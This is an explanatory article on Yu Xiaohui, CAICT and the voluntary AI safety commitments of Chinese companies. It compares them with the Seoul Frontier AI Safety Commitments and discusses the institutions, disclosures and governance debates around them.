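# Yu Xiaohui and CAICT in Chinese AI safety governance

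## Yu Xiaohui, CAICT and the bodies it works through

Yu Xiaohui (余晓晖) is a Chinese telecommunications engineer who became a vice minister of industry and information technology in September 2026. Until that year he was president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT, 中国信通院), a research and testing body under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). CAICT began working on AI safety during his presidency. It was the main organiser of the voluntary AI Safety Commitments that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024, and it worked on an expanded version published in July 2025. It also developed tests and standards for AI models.

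CAICT cannot make law, and it works on AI safety mostly through two other bodies. Companies agree on shared texts through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), an industry group founded in 2017. CAICT provides the alliance's secretariat, and Yu served as its secretary-general while he ran CAICT. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of Chinese institutions that appeared in February 2025, represents China in AI safety talks abroad. CAICT is a member. None of the three is a regulator, so the influence of what they publish depends a good deal on what the ministries do with it.

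### From network engineer to vice minister

Yu worked on communications networks before AI. In the 1990s he worked on network simulation, routing, traffic control and planning, according to a speaker's biography, 中国江苏网's *余晓晖 中国信息通信研究院副院长、工业互联网产业联盟秘书长* (2019). From 2000 he moved toward policy, leading studies of broadband, cloud computing and the industrial internet (the networking of factories and machines) and helping draft national strategies and plans. An older biography from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU's *YU Xiaohui*, lists him as chief engineer of the China Academy of Telecommunication Research (CAICT's former name), with more than 23 years as a researcher.

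By June 2019 Yu was a vice-president of CAICT and secretary-general of the Alliance of Industrial Internet. Liu Duo, who became CAICT's president in 2016, also chaired the alliance for a time, according to ITU's *Liu Duo*. The AIIA is set up similarly, with companies as members and CAICT staff doing the daily work. Yu later became president of CAICT while also holding a post in the AIIA.

On 18 September 2026, Yu was listed among the ministry's leaders at a meeting, and a trade-press item, Sina's *余晓晖出任工信部副部长* (2026), inferred from the list that he was now a vice minister. Xinhua's *国务院任免国家工作人员* (2026), the formal notice of his appointment by the State Council, China's cabinet, followed on 20 September. A short career summary, CNR's *余晓晖任工业和信息化部副部长* (2026), describes him as a former president and deputy Party secretary of CAICT. Neither the notice nor the summary names a successor at the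 academy or in the AIIA secretariat.

On paper the move brings him closer to real authority, since MIIT approves the industry standards that CAICT helps to write. His public work since then has been mostly about telecoms. At a communications exhibition on 23 September, he urged the industry to study early how AI will change its networks, according to Zhou's Xinhua report *工业和信息化部：加快信息通信网络和行业智能化升级* (2026). On 26 November he addressed a national meeting of telecoms regulators in Hefei. MIIT's official account, *全国信息通信监管工作座谈会在合肥召开* (2026), describes AI as a key technological variable and calls for smarter network defences and better supervision of data security. It does not mention the safety of AI models themselves. This record covers only ten weeks, and the minister's post above him has been vacant since 6 November, so it supports no firm conclusion either way.

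### What CAICT can and cannot do

CAICT is subordinate to MIIT. For the ministry, its researchers study technologies and advise on policy, its experts help draft plans and standards, and its laboratories test products. *China Academy of Information and Communication Technology*, a member profile published by the Connectivity Standards Alliance, an international industry body for connected devices, lists support for national strategy, policy, testing and certification in fields from 5G to AI and information security.

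CAICT cannot issue a binding rule in its own name, and a company that ignores one of its voluntary texts has broken no law. Even so, outside observers have hesitated to call it just a think tank. New America's *Profile* (2018), from a US policy institute, credits it with "significant regulatory roles". CAICT can have such roles without binding powers because whoever writes a technical standard and runs the test decides much of what compliance means in practice, even when an official elsewhere signs the rule. But this influence comes from the ministry and lasts only as long as the ministry wants CAICT's drafts.

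Chinese has a single common term, *anquan* (安全), for both safety, meaning protection from accidents, and security, meaning protection from attack. When the United Kingdom renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, English speakers took it as a change of emphasis, but *anquan* can translate both names. Chinese officials also extend the word to political control of content. China's 2023 regulation on generative AI requires providers to carry out *anquan* evaluations. *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, describes these evaluations as aimed primarily at politically sensitive output. A Chinese company that reports passing an *anquan* test may therefore have shown that its model refuses to help with a weapon, resists hackers or avoids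 forbidden political topics, depending on what the test covered.

### From research paper to regulation

CAICT's ideas travel along a fairly regular route, and their legal force changes at each stage.

CAICT staff first study a problem, sometimes one that foreign governments and companies have already framed, and work out a position. They then take it to a working group of the AIIA, where the companies it would affect can object. Industry has the most say at this stage, which is also when an awkward demand is easiest to soften.

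The group produces a voluntary text that companies may sign. A company that signs and falls short risks little beyond its reputation. Parts of the text can then go into a technical standard, which turns general promises into things a laboratory can measure. MIIT approves the YD/T series of standards for the communications industry, but these are only recommended, so firms may decline to follow them. Regulation comes last, if at all, and CAICT can only advise on it because the decision belongs to government departments, including MIIT and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator.

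The 2024 Commitments show the early part of this route. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI developers from several countries promised to set risk thresholds, levels of danger at which they would have to act. Zhipu AI was the only Chinese company to sign at the time. Seven months later, the AIIA had a domestic text with 17 signatories, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. Singer and colleagues see this as a foreign idea entering China on Chinese terms, through an alliance that MIIT guides. They leave open whether CAICT and the AIIA can use it to bring Chinese and international standards closer together.

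It is harder to establish whether the later part of the route works. The evidence people usually cite is a joint pledge on self-discipline that the AIIA issued in 2019. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the pledge helped form the basis of the rules China introduced on recommendation algorithms in 2021 and on deepfakes in 2022. If that is right, a voluntary AIIA text became binding law within about three years, and the 2024 Commitments deserve attention as a possible draft of future regulation.

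The timing fits, and so does the institutional path. MIIT, CAICT's parent ministry, issued both sets of rules jointly with the Cyberspace Administration and other departments, so people who had worked on the pledge would have had an obvious channel to those drafting the rules.

The evidence goes little further than that, and there are reasons to discount it. The pledge dealt in broad principles, which were already common by 2021. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, had led work on another set in 2019, which included the idea that AI should be safe and controllable. The Ministry of Science and Technology published ethical norms in 2021 that called for keeping AI under human control. A regulation could therefore have shared themes with the AIIA pledge without being influenced by it. The binding parts of the regulations are also much more specific than any principle. The deepfake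 rules, for example, require conspicuous labels on synthetic content. Singer and colleagues, in their history of the same regulations, give a different motive, the Party's wish to keep generated content from undermining its control of information, and do not mention the pledge.

The case would be much stronger with evidence that wording passed from the pledge into the regulations, or with testimony from someone who drafted them. Without such evidence, it is believable that the pledge "helped", but calling it a "basis" for the regulations is too strong. The pledge probably gave officials some vocabulary and a sense of what companies would accept. The state's worry about online content would likely have produced rules on algorithms and deepfakes anyway. This matters for the newer commitments because Beijing has not had an equally powerful motive to act on extreme risks from AI. Singer and colleagues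 judge that the leadership's immediate priority has been innovation and growth.

### CnAISDA and CAICT's work abroad

CnAISDA came about because governments outside China were setting up AI safety institutes, which study and test advanced models. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first ones in November 2023, and other countries followed. Through 2024 several Chinese groups appeared to be competing to become the national equivalent. CnAISDA, introduced at a side event of the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, joined the leading institutions in one network instead of giving the role to any one group.

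CnAISDA's members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, which is represented by Wei Kai, the head of its AI institute. MIIT has a second research body in the network, the China Center for Information Industry Development. Singer and colleagues were surprised by its inclusion because it had done little on AI. They suggest that it may be there to provide support services, or to represent industrial development alongside the safety specialists. The network is centred on Tsinghua. CnAISDA's address and telephone number are at the university, as are several of its best-known figures, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao and the policy scholar Xue Lan. CAICT has far less control over CnAISDA than over the AIIA.

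As of June 2025, the network appeared to have no dedicated staff, research teams or budget of its own, whereas the British institute had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time employees. Its website existed only in English, which suggests that it was meant for a foreign audience. Fu Ying said that the network had government support, but Singer and colleagues could not establish which department had given it. They thought it might have been the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency. If so, MIIT would not be the network's patron, even though MIIT's own academy belongs to it.

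The founding document is more ambitious than these resources, at least in English. The English version calls on scientists and governments to "set early warning thresholds for AI systems" that could pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese version calls only for early warning about such systems and doesn't mention thresholds. Early warning alone doesn't commit anyone to a specific limit, set in advance, that they could later be shown to have crossed. The difference may only be loose translation, but anyone who quotes the English text as evidence that Chinese institutions have endorsed risk thresholds should check the Chinese first.

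One of CAICT's other channels abroad is the China-BRICS AI Development and Cooperation Center, which China set up in 2024 to work with the BRICS group of emerging economies. The center puts more emphasis on development and access to the technology than the meetings in Paris and Seoul. It also serves countries that have mostly been outside the talks with Western safety institutes, which CAICT takes part in through a separate network.

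### Is CAICT China's AI safety institute?

CnAISDA is officially China's counterpart to the foreign AI safety institutes. Fu Ying has presented it that way, and Singer and colleagues accept the description, with the reservation that CnAISDA does only part of the job. The British and American institutes test models themselves, for instance for the ability to assist with cyberattacks or dangerous biology, and also represent their countries abroad. CnAISDA took on the representation but showed few signs of wanting to do the testing.

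CnAISDA's members do the testing, and CAICT's work looks closer to that of a foreign AI safety institute than the network's does. CAICT evaluates models, carries out research and works on standards, which are roughly the three tasks Britain gave its institute in 2023. CnAISDA also lacked a permanent organisation with laboratories and a channel to a ministry, which CAICT has.

The comparison is flawed for two reasons. First, CAICT has no exclusive mandate. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence also run safety evaluations, and the Chinese government seems to prefer having several evaluators because it doesn't have to choose a winner. Second, CAICT answers to the ministry responsible for growing China's technology industry, and it runs the secretariat of an alliance whose members build the models it tests. British and American testers also depend on the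 goodwill of companies, but they do not manage the companies' trade alliance.

Western analysts consider CAICT important but don't treat it as the centre of Chinese AI safety. Singer and colleagues place it among the country's most significant institutions working on frontier risks, meaning those from the most capable general-purpose models. They expect CnAISDA's real effect to come through members such as CAICT and the political capital those members gained from the launch. Evaluations by CAICT and its two peers cover risks ranging from outputs that harm China's national image to advice on making dangerous chemicals, but Singer and colleagues write that the quality of these evaluations is sometimes unclear.

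## What Yu has said about AI risk and governance

Yu's fullest reported remarks on AI risk come from a panel on 25 March 2026 at the Boao Forum for Asia, an annual conference of politicians, executives and academics in Hainan. Speaking as president of CAICT, he said that many users underestimate the risks of AI, that mainstream models in China and abroad still have safety problems, and that the companies building the models bear much of the responsibility for fixing those problems. His reported remarks since becoming vice minister have been about industrial adoption, computing power and standards.

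Yu did not give a second speech on the subject in April. The later reports that suggest he did all draw on one China Daily feature about the Boao conference, Li Jiaying's *Asia turns a new leaf in its AI ascent* (13 April 2026). The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, posted the second half of the feature on its website. That half calls him only "Yu of the CAICT", so his remarks look like a speech to the organisation itself. *Asia deepens AI leadership as AI+ transforms key industries* (2026), a reprint of the full text in the Thai newspaper The Nation, identifies him as Yu Xiaohui and places him on a Boao panel.

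Both the feature and a separate newsflash mostly paraphrase him. They show what he chose to raise, but give little of his reasoning.

### Eager users and responsible developers

At Boao, Yu gave the example of an open-source AI agent nicknamed "lobster". An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with limited supervision, so it can take wrong actions as well as give bad answers. According to GMT8 Press' newsflash *Yu Xiaohui, Dean of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology* (2026), Yu said many people were keen to try the agent even though they did not understand it well. He recalled similar excitement among people outside the industry when DeepSeek released its model around the Spring Festival of 2025.

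Yu was calling on AI companies in China and abroad to strengthen the security of their models and agents, not asking the public to calm down. In the same remarks, he praised Chinese companies for exploring new technology and said the energy this brings is an important reason for the country's breakthroughs.

There is a sensible argument for putting the burden on developers, though neither source attributes it to Yu. A person who doesn't understand an agent can't judge which files or accounts it should have access to. The developer knows more and can set safer defaults for everyone.

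The argument is weakest for open-source software, the kind of product Yu chose as his example. The original developer can add protections to its own version, but anyone can copy the software, remove them and pass it on, and users may not know which version they have installed. Responsibility then has to extend to whoever modified, hosted or deployed the software, and Yu's reported remarks don't cover those people.

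The risks he named at Boao were flaws in models and agents, made worse by users who underestimate what could go wrong. Deliberate misuse, job losses and loss of human control do not appear in either account. Other speakers at the conference raised some of these. The Nation reported that Jenny Shipley, a former prime minister of New Zealand, warned about jobs, privacy and the digital divide. Zhang Yaqin, who heads an AI institute at Tsinghua University, wanted every agent to be traceable to an accountable entity and AI systems to be banned from copying themselves without restriction. Zhang's proposals would be easier to enforce than Yu's call for companies to do better, because an inspector could check compliance.

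### The 15 to 30 percent figure

In the China Daily text, Yu says that leading language models, both Chinese and foreign, still have "15 to 30 per cent of safety-related issues" to address. The figure is hard to interpret. GMT8 Press attributed it to "relevant tests", but its English version omits the noun and reads only that the models "are about 15% to 30%". Neither account identifies the tests, the models or what was counted.

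The 15 to 30 percent figure is most likely a failure rate, meaning that models respond unsafely to that share of test prompts. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, published in ChinAI, a newsletter of translations from Chinese, notes that CAICT was already assessing models in 2025, so Yu may have been citing results from his own laboratories. But the China Daily wording could also mean that developers have fixed most of the problems they know about and 15 to 30 percent remain. In that case, the figure would not show how often a model misbehaves.

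Even a failure rate means little unless the reader knows which prompts the test used. A hypothetical model that fails 30 percent of prompts written to trick it and 1 percent of ordinary questions would have a failure rate of 30 percent on a test made up entirely of trick prompts, but 15.5 percent if half the prompts were ordinary questions. The same model could therefore produce both ends of Yu's range without any change in its safety.

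Chinese *anquan* tests may also include political questions, and a foreign model could fail these by giving answers that are legal where its developer is based. Yu's range may include such failures.

The number is therefore useful as evidence about Yu, but not as an estimate of how dangerous current models are. He applied the same range to Chinese and foreign models, when he could have presented unsafe AI as a foreign problem, and he said publicly that substantial work remained.

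### When development and safety conflict

China's standard official formula is to give equal weight to development and security (发展与安全并重). The Fudan University scholar Yao Xu (姚旭) applied it to the country's domestic rules and diplomacy in *Balancing AI Innovation and Security in China* (2025). At the Shanghai AI conference in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang called for a global consensus on balancing development and security, according to eNCA's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security*.

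Giving both aims equal weight doesn't settle what to do when they conflict. If a company's popular agent failed a fifth of its safety tests, someone who weighed both aims equally could withdraw it, restrict it to expert users, or keep it on sale while engineers fixed it.

Yu's reported answer at Boao was closest to the last of these. He wanted companies to harden their products and cited CAICT's existing voluntary approach, saying that his team had persuaded more than ten leading Chinese companies to make safety commitments and disclose information. A developer can do all of this without delaying a release. He does not call for a pause in development, a licence for powerful models or a risk threshold for withholding a product in either account. Both accounts are short, so this isn't evidence that he opposes such measures.

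Texts that CAICT produced during his presidency come closer to making an argument. Under the 2025 Framework, whose release he led in Shanghai, companies are to use high-level security to support high-quality development, according to the text republished by the Chinese security site 安全内参 (2025). A CAICT governance report dated January 2026 compares development to a flywheel, in which innovation leads to use and use leads to more innovation. Its preface argues that the industry can keep growing only if the flywheel has a "safety core".

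Both texts present safety as a condition of lasting growth. That gives a ministry responsible for industry a good reason to pay for safety work, and the claim is probably true for many ordinary failures, since customers leave products that leak their data. The argument is less useful for a model that is profitable and reliable in normal use but has a small chance of causing a very large accident. Slowing that model down might reduce growth, and an argument based on growth gives its developer little reason to accept the loss. These are institutional texts, so they show what CAICT was willing to publish under Yu more than what he personally believes.

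### Cooperation through models and standards

At Boao, Yu talked about international cooperation mainly as a way to spread AI. He said that countries in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and elsewhere in Asia had strong demand for AI, and that China's open-source models gave them "an important foundation" for building sovereign models suited to their own languages and needs. Li also reported that Yu saw room for regional cooperation on computing infrastructure and standards.

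The offer is attractive to a country that can't afford to train a large model from scratch. It also raises the same problem as the "lobster" agent, on a larger scale. A government that adapts a Chinese model becomes one of its developers, and its changes may weaken the original safeguards. If the result is unsafe, Yu's principle that developers are responsible leaves unclear how to divide the blame between that government and the original Chinese developer. Standards could help by specifying which tests to repeat after a model has been adapted. The report of his remarks gives no detail on what the standards would cover.

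Little of this is particular to Yu. Ke Jixin, another MIIT vice minister, told the Shanghai AI conference on 17 July 2026 that the ministry would offer the world high-performance open-source models and speed up urgently needed standards. Yu had said much the same earlier, but shared policy explains the resemblance better than his influence does.

The 2025 Framework is also the clearest text connected with Yu on safety cooperation. It asks companies to join international discussions and share their experience of identifying and controlling risks. His reported Boao remarks don't mention joint testing, a shared system for reporting incidents, or limits that all countries would observe.

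### Xi's speech in Shanghai

Xi Jinping spoke in person at the Shanghai AI conference for the first time in July 2026, four months after Boao. His speech went further than Yu's reported remarks. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a Stanford University project's collection of expert commentary, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies highlighted Xi's reference to "loss of control" (失控). It was his first known use of the phrase about AI specifically, though in January he had used it about future technologies in general.

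Arcesati did not think the speech made clear that China's leaders share AI safety researchers' concern about systems that pursue aims their developers never intended. Chinese policy has long called for "controllable" AI, which can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She found a stronger hint of that concern in Xi's distinction between "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险), because inherent risks could include flaws in a model's design.

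Yu's Boao remarks belong mostly on the inherent side of that distinction, since they were about defects in models and agents. He made them before Xi gave the subject a prominent place in a public speech, but testing models for defects was already part of CAICT's job, so it would be a stretch to call him a forerunner. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group offered a simpler explanation for the change among top leaders, which is that Chinese models had come close to the frontier. While they lagged, officials could treat the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem and regulate applications instead.

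Xi and Yu also proposed different remedies. According to Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, Xi called for new laws, technical systems to monitor risks and emergency response mechanisms. She expected more testing before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies can publish. In March, Yu had relied on developers' sense of responsibility and on voluntary commitments. The academy he heads has no power to regulate, so the contrast may reflect his position more than his opinions. Both men supported open source. Schaefer noted that Xi renewed China's support for it despite the safety concerns.

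Some Chinese scientists have gone further than Xi's speech or Yu's remarks, as reported. Yi Zeng, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the UN Security Council that AI poses a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes his statement and comes from MIRI, a US institute that campaigns on the dangers of superintelligence. A prominent Chinese researcher can therefore raise the subject in an official forum abroad. An official under an industry ministry may have less freedom to do so, and Yu's reported remarks in 2026 don't mention extinction risk.

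### What he has said as vice minister

Yu's first reported speech on AI as vice minister, at the telecoms exhibition on 23 September 2026, was mainly about building networks. He wanted MIIT's industries to prepare for AI's effects on them, develop satellite internet and connect computing centres more closely.

In remarks reported on 16 October, as MIIT published a catalogue of more than 1,000 industrial uses of AI, Yu called manufacturing the main battlefield for applying the technology. He described China's complete industrial system as an important advantage and wanted the 60-billion-yuan national AI fund to draw in private capital. The ministry's immediate worry was slow adoption. Wei Liang, a vice-president of CAICT, said nearly half of industrial AI applications were still stuck at the pilot stage.

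In October, Yu also called for a batch of specialised agents for industries such as raw materials, equipment and electronics. The report of his remarks does not mention security, although in March he had urged companies to make agents more secure. The two positions are compatible if the new agents get proper testing, and a broadcaster's summary of a manufacturing event could easily have left out a sentence on safety. But an agent that controls equipment in a steelworks can do kinds of damage that a chatbot can't, so this would have been a natural place to repeat the warning.

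Most of the October message was standard ministry language. At a press conference on 26 August, Xin Guobin, another MIIT vice minister, had also promised to let practical applications lead AI development. But Xin included safety governance among the ministry's aims for the next five years and mentioned trials of ethics reviews in several cities.

In his October remarks, Yu called for quick publication of the 2026 edition of the national guidelines for AI industry standards. This could matter more for safety than the rest of his remarks, because the guidelines will steer what the ministry's committees write next. Those standards could bring requirements for testing AI agents into Chinese factories, but it is unclear from the reported remarks whether the guidelines will include such requirements.

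## The safety commitments of Chinese AI companies

In the 2024 Commitments, which Yu cited at Boao, companies promised to set up safety teams, test models before release, protect data and infrastructure, be open about their models' limits and do safety research. Neither the 2024 Commitments nor the 2025 Framework commits companies to hold back a model they can't make safe. Signatories of the Seoul Commitments did promise this, although eight of the 20 had still not published the required plans by December 2025.

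### How the 2024 Commitments came about

The organisers of the Seoul Commitments approached Chinese companies before the May 2024 summit, but only Zhipu signed there, according to Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025). Singer doesn't think the others necessarily lacked interest.

CAICT's text came seven months after the Seoul one and was so similar that Singer believed Seoul had directly inspired it. He saw a familiar pattern of China starting a domestic project in its own political language and then moving toward an international one. China had announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the British-led Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in November 2023. By the same logic, the 2024 Commitments could have prepared Chinese companies to sign the Seoul text at the Paris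 summit in February 2025, but few ever signed it. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) lists three Chinese companies among the 20 Seoul signers: Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI.

All three were also among the 17 first signers of the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). Other developers of large models on the list include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei and ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine. China Mobile and an AI subsidiary of China Telecom also signed, as did the payments company Ant, the security firm 360, iFlytek, Fourth Paradigm, and SenseTime and Megvii, which are best known for facial recognition. Moonshot AI, which Singer mentions alongside DeepSeek as a maker of advanced reasoning models, was not among the first signers. The number of signers had risen to 22 by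 January 2026, according to CAICT's governance report of that month, which doesn't name the newcomers.

The commitments may be general partly because the signers include different kinds of companies. A phone operator and a facial recognition company can both appoint a safety lead and encrypt customer data, but a promise about the most dangerous abilities of frontier models would have applied to only some of the signers.

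### What the companies promised

The first of the six clauses is about organisation. Each company puts someone in charge of AI safety and security, sets up a specialist team and manages risk from development to use. It also sets "realistic" risk baselines and takes "appropriate" measures when it releases a model as open source, and it decides for itself what those two words mean.

Under the second clause, specialists red-team a model before the company releases or updates it. For large models, they prioritize understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. A tester working from that list would look for bad medical advice before checking whether the model could help someone grow a pathogen. The clause doesn't define what counts as failing a test.

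The third and fourth clauses are close to ordinary cybersecurity. Companies commit to encrypting users' data and protecting their training data from poisoning, in which an attacker inserts corrupt material to distort a model. They also commit to running simulated break-ins on their own systems and preparing for emergencies. Singer considers these requirements more comprehensive than anything in the Seoul text.

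Under the fifth clause, on transparency, companies commit to disclosing their safety measures and telling the public about a model's capabilities, limits and possible risks, but they don't have to publish test results. Under the sixth, they commit to studying newer applications such as agents and robots, looking for bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements", and to sharing what they find.

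The signers accept "the oversight of all stakeholders", but the text names no inspector, deadline or penalty.

Zhang and colleagues quote a stronger version of these promises, including "alignment checks" throughout a model's life. Those words don't appear in the alliance's English text or in either language of the 2025 Framework. The published clause on model testing covers the period before a release or update, so the companies should be credited only with a commitment to test then.

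### What changed in 2025

Yu presented CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) in Shanghai with representatives of Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and MIIT's other research body in CnAISDA. The Framework's first five clauses are almost identical to those of 2024, but the sixth is different and the seventh is new.

In the revised sixth clause, companies promise to assess how people might abuse AI "in frontier fields" and to prevent misuse in high-risk scenarios. The clause doesn't mention any particular weapon or capability. Zhang and colleagues call it a "possible nod" to catastrophic misuse, which seems about right.

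The same revision removed the passage on bias, discrimination and uncontrollable elements in agents and robots. CAICT's notice mentions the addition but not the removal. Companies now have a clearer duty to guard against dangerous users, but no longer have an explicit duty to study systems that escape their operators' control. The drafters may have thought the clause's general call for frontier safety research still covered the subject.

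The new seventh clause calls for international exchanges on risk and for companies to support public education and training so that more people can benefit from AI. It doesn't require companies to share test results or report accidents.

The English preamble describes self-discipline as a way to gain the trust of "the international community", while the Chinese version refers to 社会信任, the trust of society. The drafters seem to have had two audiences in mind.

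### Comparison with the Seoul Commitments

The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) apply only to frontier AI and focus on severe risks. The Chinese texts cover more kinds of models and more routine problems.

| Subject | 2024 Commitments | 2025 Framework | Seoul Commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | AI models generally, with extra tests for large ones | Same | Frontier models and systems only |
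| Limits on risk | Risk baselines | Same | Thresholds for intolerable risk, with reasons and examples |
| Testing | Red-teaming before release or update | Same | Risk assessment before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training; internal and external red-teaming |
| If risk stays too high | General mitigation process | Same, plus prevention of misuse in high-risk scenarios | No development or deployment |
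| Security | Training data, user data and infrastructure | Same | Cybersecurity, insider threats and unreleased model weights |
| Publication | Safety measures, capabilities, limits and risks | Same | A safety framework and information on how the company is carrying it out |
| Role of outsiders | General oversight by stakeholders | Same | Explanation of any outside role; more detail for trusted bodies, including governments, as appropriate |
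| Research | Risks in new applications, including uncontrollable elements | General frontier safety research and assessment of misuse | Societal risks of frontier models |
| Cooperation | No separate clause | International dialogue and shared experience | Work toward information sharing and contributions to best practice and standards |

A company that signed the Seoul commitments has to decide in advance what level of severe risk would be intolerable, explain how it chose that threshold and monitor how close its models come to it. If safeguards can't keep the risk below the threshold, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

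A risk baseline (安全风险基线) could serve the same purpose. A company might decide that any model that gives useful help with a nerve agent fails its baseline, and refuse to release it. But the Chinese texts let each company set its own baseline, and don't require it to publish the baseline or do anything specific when a model fails to meet it.

CAICT's experts are familiar with the stricter approach. In their governance report, they advise companies to decide how much frontier risk they will accept, and cite OpenAI's framework as an example. They say OpenAI deploys only models of medium risk or below. But their summary of the Seoul Commitments in the same report describes a promise to complete specified tests before release and omits the promise to stop. A Chinese reader who relied on that summary would think the two sets of commitments were closer than they are.

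Under the Seoul promise, each company sets its own thresholds and may revise its approach if it explains the change publicly. It can therefore keep releasing models by setting a high threshold or judging its own safeguards generously.

### A model that could help make a biological weapon

Suppose a company's testers find, a week before release, that its new model gives someone with basic laboratory training real help in making a dangerous virus.

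Under the 2024 Commitments, the company would have to follow its own process for reducing the risk and tell the public about it. It could add a filter for questions about viruses, describe the danger in the documentation and release the model on schedule. Critics might call the filter too weak, but they would have no agreed level of risk to measure it against.

The 2025 Framework would add a duty to prevent misuse in high-risk scenarios, but it doesn't specify how much prevention is enough. Releasing the model with no safeguards would clearly breach that duty, while a filter that stopped most attempts at misuse might satisfy it.

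A company that signed the Seoul commitments should already have thresholds for severe risks, and help with a biological weapon is an obvious candidate for one. If the model had crossed that threshold, the company would have to add safeguards and assess the remaining risk. If that risk was still too high, the company would have to stop developing the model and could not release it.

The difference is greatest when a company plans to publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because users can then try to remove the safeguards. A company that signed the Seoul commitments has to consider how well its safeguards would withstand foreseeable misuse, so it would struggle to justify an open release. Under the Chinese texts, a company must take "appropriate" measures for open source, which could mean withholding the weights or just attaching a warning.

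Chinese regulators might still block a public service built on the model after its mandatory *anquan* evaluation, but Zhang and colleagues find that current rules mostly target harmful content and security problems, not catastrophic risks. A February 2024 draft of a national standard did mention biological and chemical weapons. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to build on that draft by requiring tests for dangerous capabilities.

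### Why the Chinese texts have no promise to stop

Singer suggests an economic explanation, though he cites no evidence from the drafters. Beijing wants AI to strengthen growth, and it wants companies to know that the crackdown on technology firms earlier in the decade is over. Fixed limits on what companies may build could make them think otherwise.

This account is plausible, especially as Zhipu had already accepted thresholds in Seoul. Not all Chinese developers opposed them, so the omission may have had more to do with what CAICT and MIIT wanted from a text for the whole industry than with developers' objections.

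By July 2025, the drafters also had a Chinese example to draw on. Around the time of the Shanghai conference, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published a risk framework with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. Crossing a red line can lead to restrictions on further development or release. The 2025 Framework, which the laboratory helped present with Yu, contains no such lines.

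Distrust of foreign rules may also be part of the explanation. Dong Ting of Tsinghua University argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026) that terms such as "frontier threshold" have become tools of US industrial policy, used to protect some companies and justify export controls. She still accepts that frontier models pose real biological, chemical and cyber risks, and wants rigorous tests of dangerous capabilities before release. She mainly objects to American companies and institutions setting the standards for everyone else.

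Singer also argues that MIIT's backing gives the 2024 Commitments more weight than a similar pledge would have in the West. Chinese industry initiatives usually follow government priorities, and companies have good reason to cooperate with the ministry that oversees their sector. He adds that earlier AIIA work foreshadowed regulation, although the evidence for that link is thin.

MIIT's influence probably helped attract signers and get them to report on their work. But that influence can only push companies toward what the ministry wants, and nothing in the texts suggests that the ministry wanted them to promise to withhold dangerous models.

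### The disclosures of July 2025

Eighteen companies disclosed in July 2025 how they were carrying out the 2024 Commitments, and CAICT published the results on its AI hub, a public website. Its governance report counts 43 examples, which cover team structures, risk management plans, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency response. The report doesn't name the companies. If all 18 had signed the commitments, at least one must have joined after the original 17.

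Eighteen companies each made six commitments, for a total of 108. If each of the 43 examples dealt with a different commitment, they would cover about 40 percent of the total. CAICT calls the examples "typical practices", so the companies may well have done more than they listed. But because the companies chose their own examples, they could have left out commitments they neglected.

CAICT's January report doesn't describe any completed checks of the companies' disclosures or announce a second round of disclosures. CAICT suggests that companies could in future use testing, controlled trials and outside partners to confirm that what they disclose is true and works in practice. It had already named testing as a next step when it announced the 2025 Framework.

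The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) recommends coordinated verification so that others can check, compare and track safety commitments over time. For risks with widespread and hard-to-reverse consequences, it also recommends capability thresholds set in advance and a way to shut systems down. Wei Kai and other CAICT staff contributed to the report, as did people from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax and Tencent. The report is closer to the Seoul commitments than either Chinese text is, but it does not commit the contributors or their employers to anything.

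Dong writes that, from Washington's perspective, even a sincere safety pledge offers little reassurance without outside verification. She wants third parties to run tests that others can repeat, and to keep running them after release.

### Did DeepSeek drop out?

*Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) describes DeepSeek as "conspicuously absent" from the second round of commitments. A refusal to renew its promises would be a bad sign, because DeepSeek is one of China's leading developers of open models.

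A reader disputed this in a comment below the article, arguing that companies hadn't signed the 2025 text yet because it was a plan for the AIIA's future work. The reader added that DeepSeek and others had just disclosed how they had carried out the first commitments, and linked to CAICT's AI hub.

CAICT's documents mostly support the reader's claim about the signatures. CnAISDA's text describes the network's members as launching the Framework, and the notice published with it doesn't list any companies. The January report gives a total of 22 signers for the 2024 Commitments and none for the Framework. Without a list of signers, we can infer very little from DeepSeek's absence.

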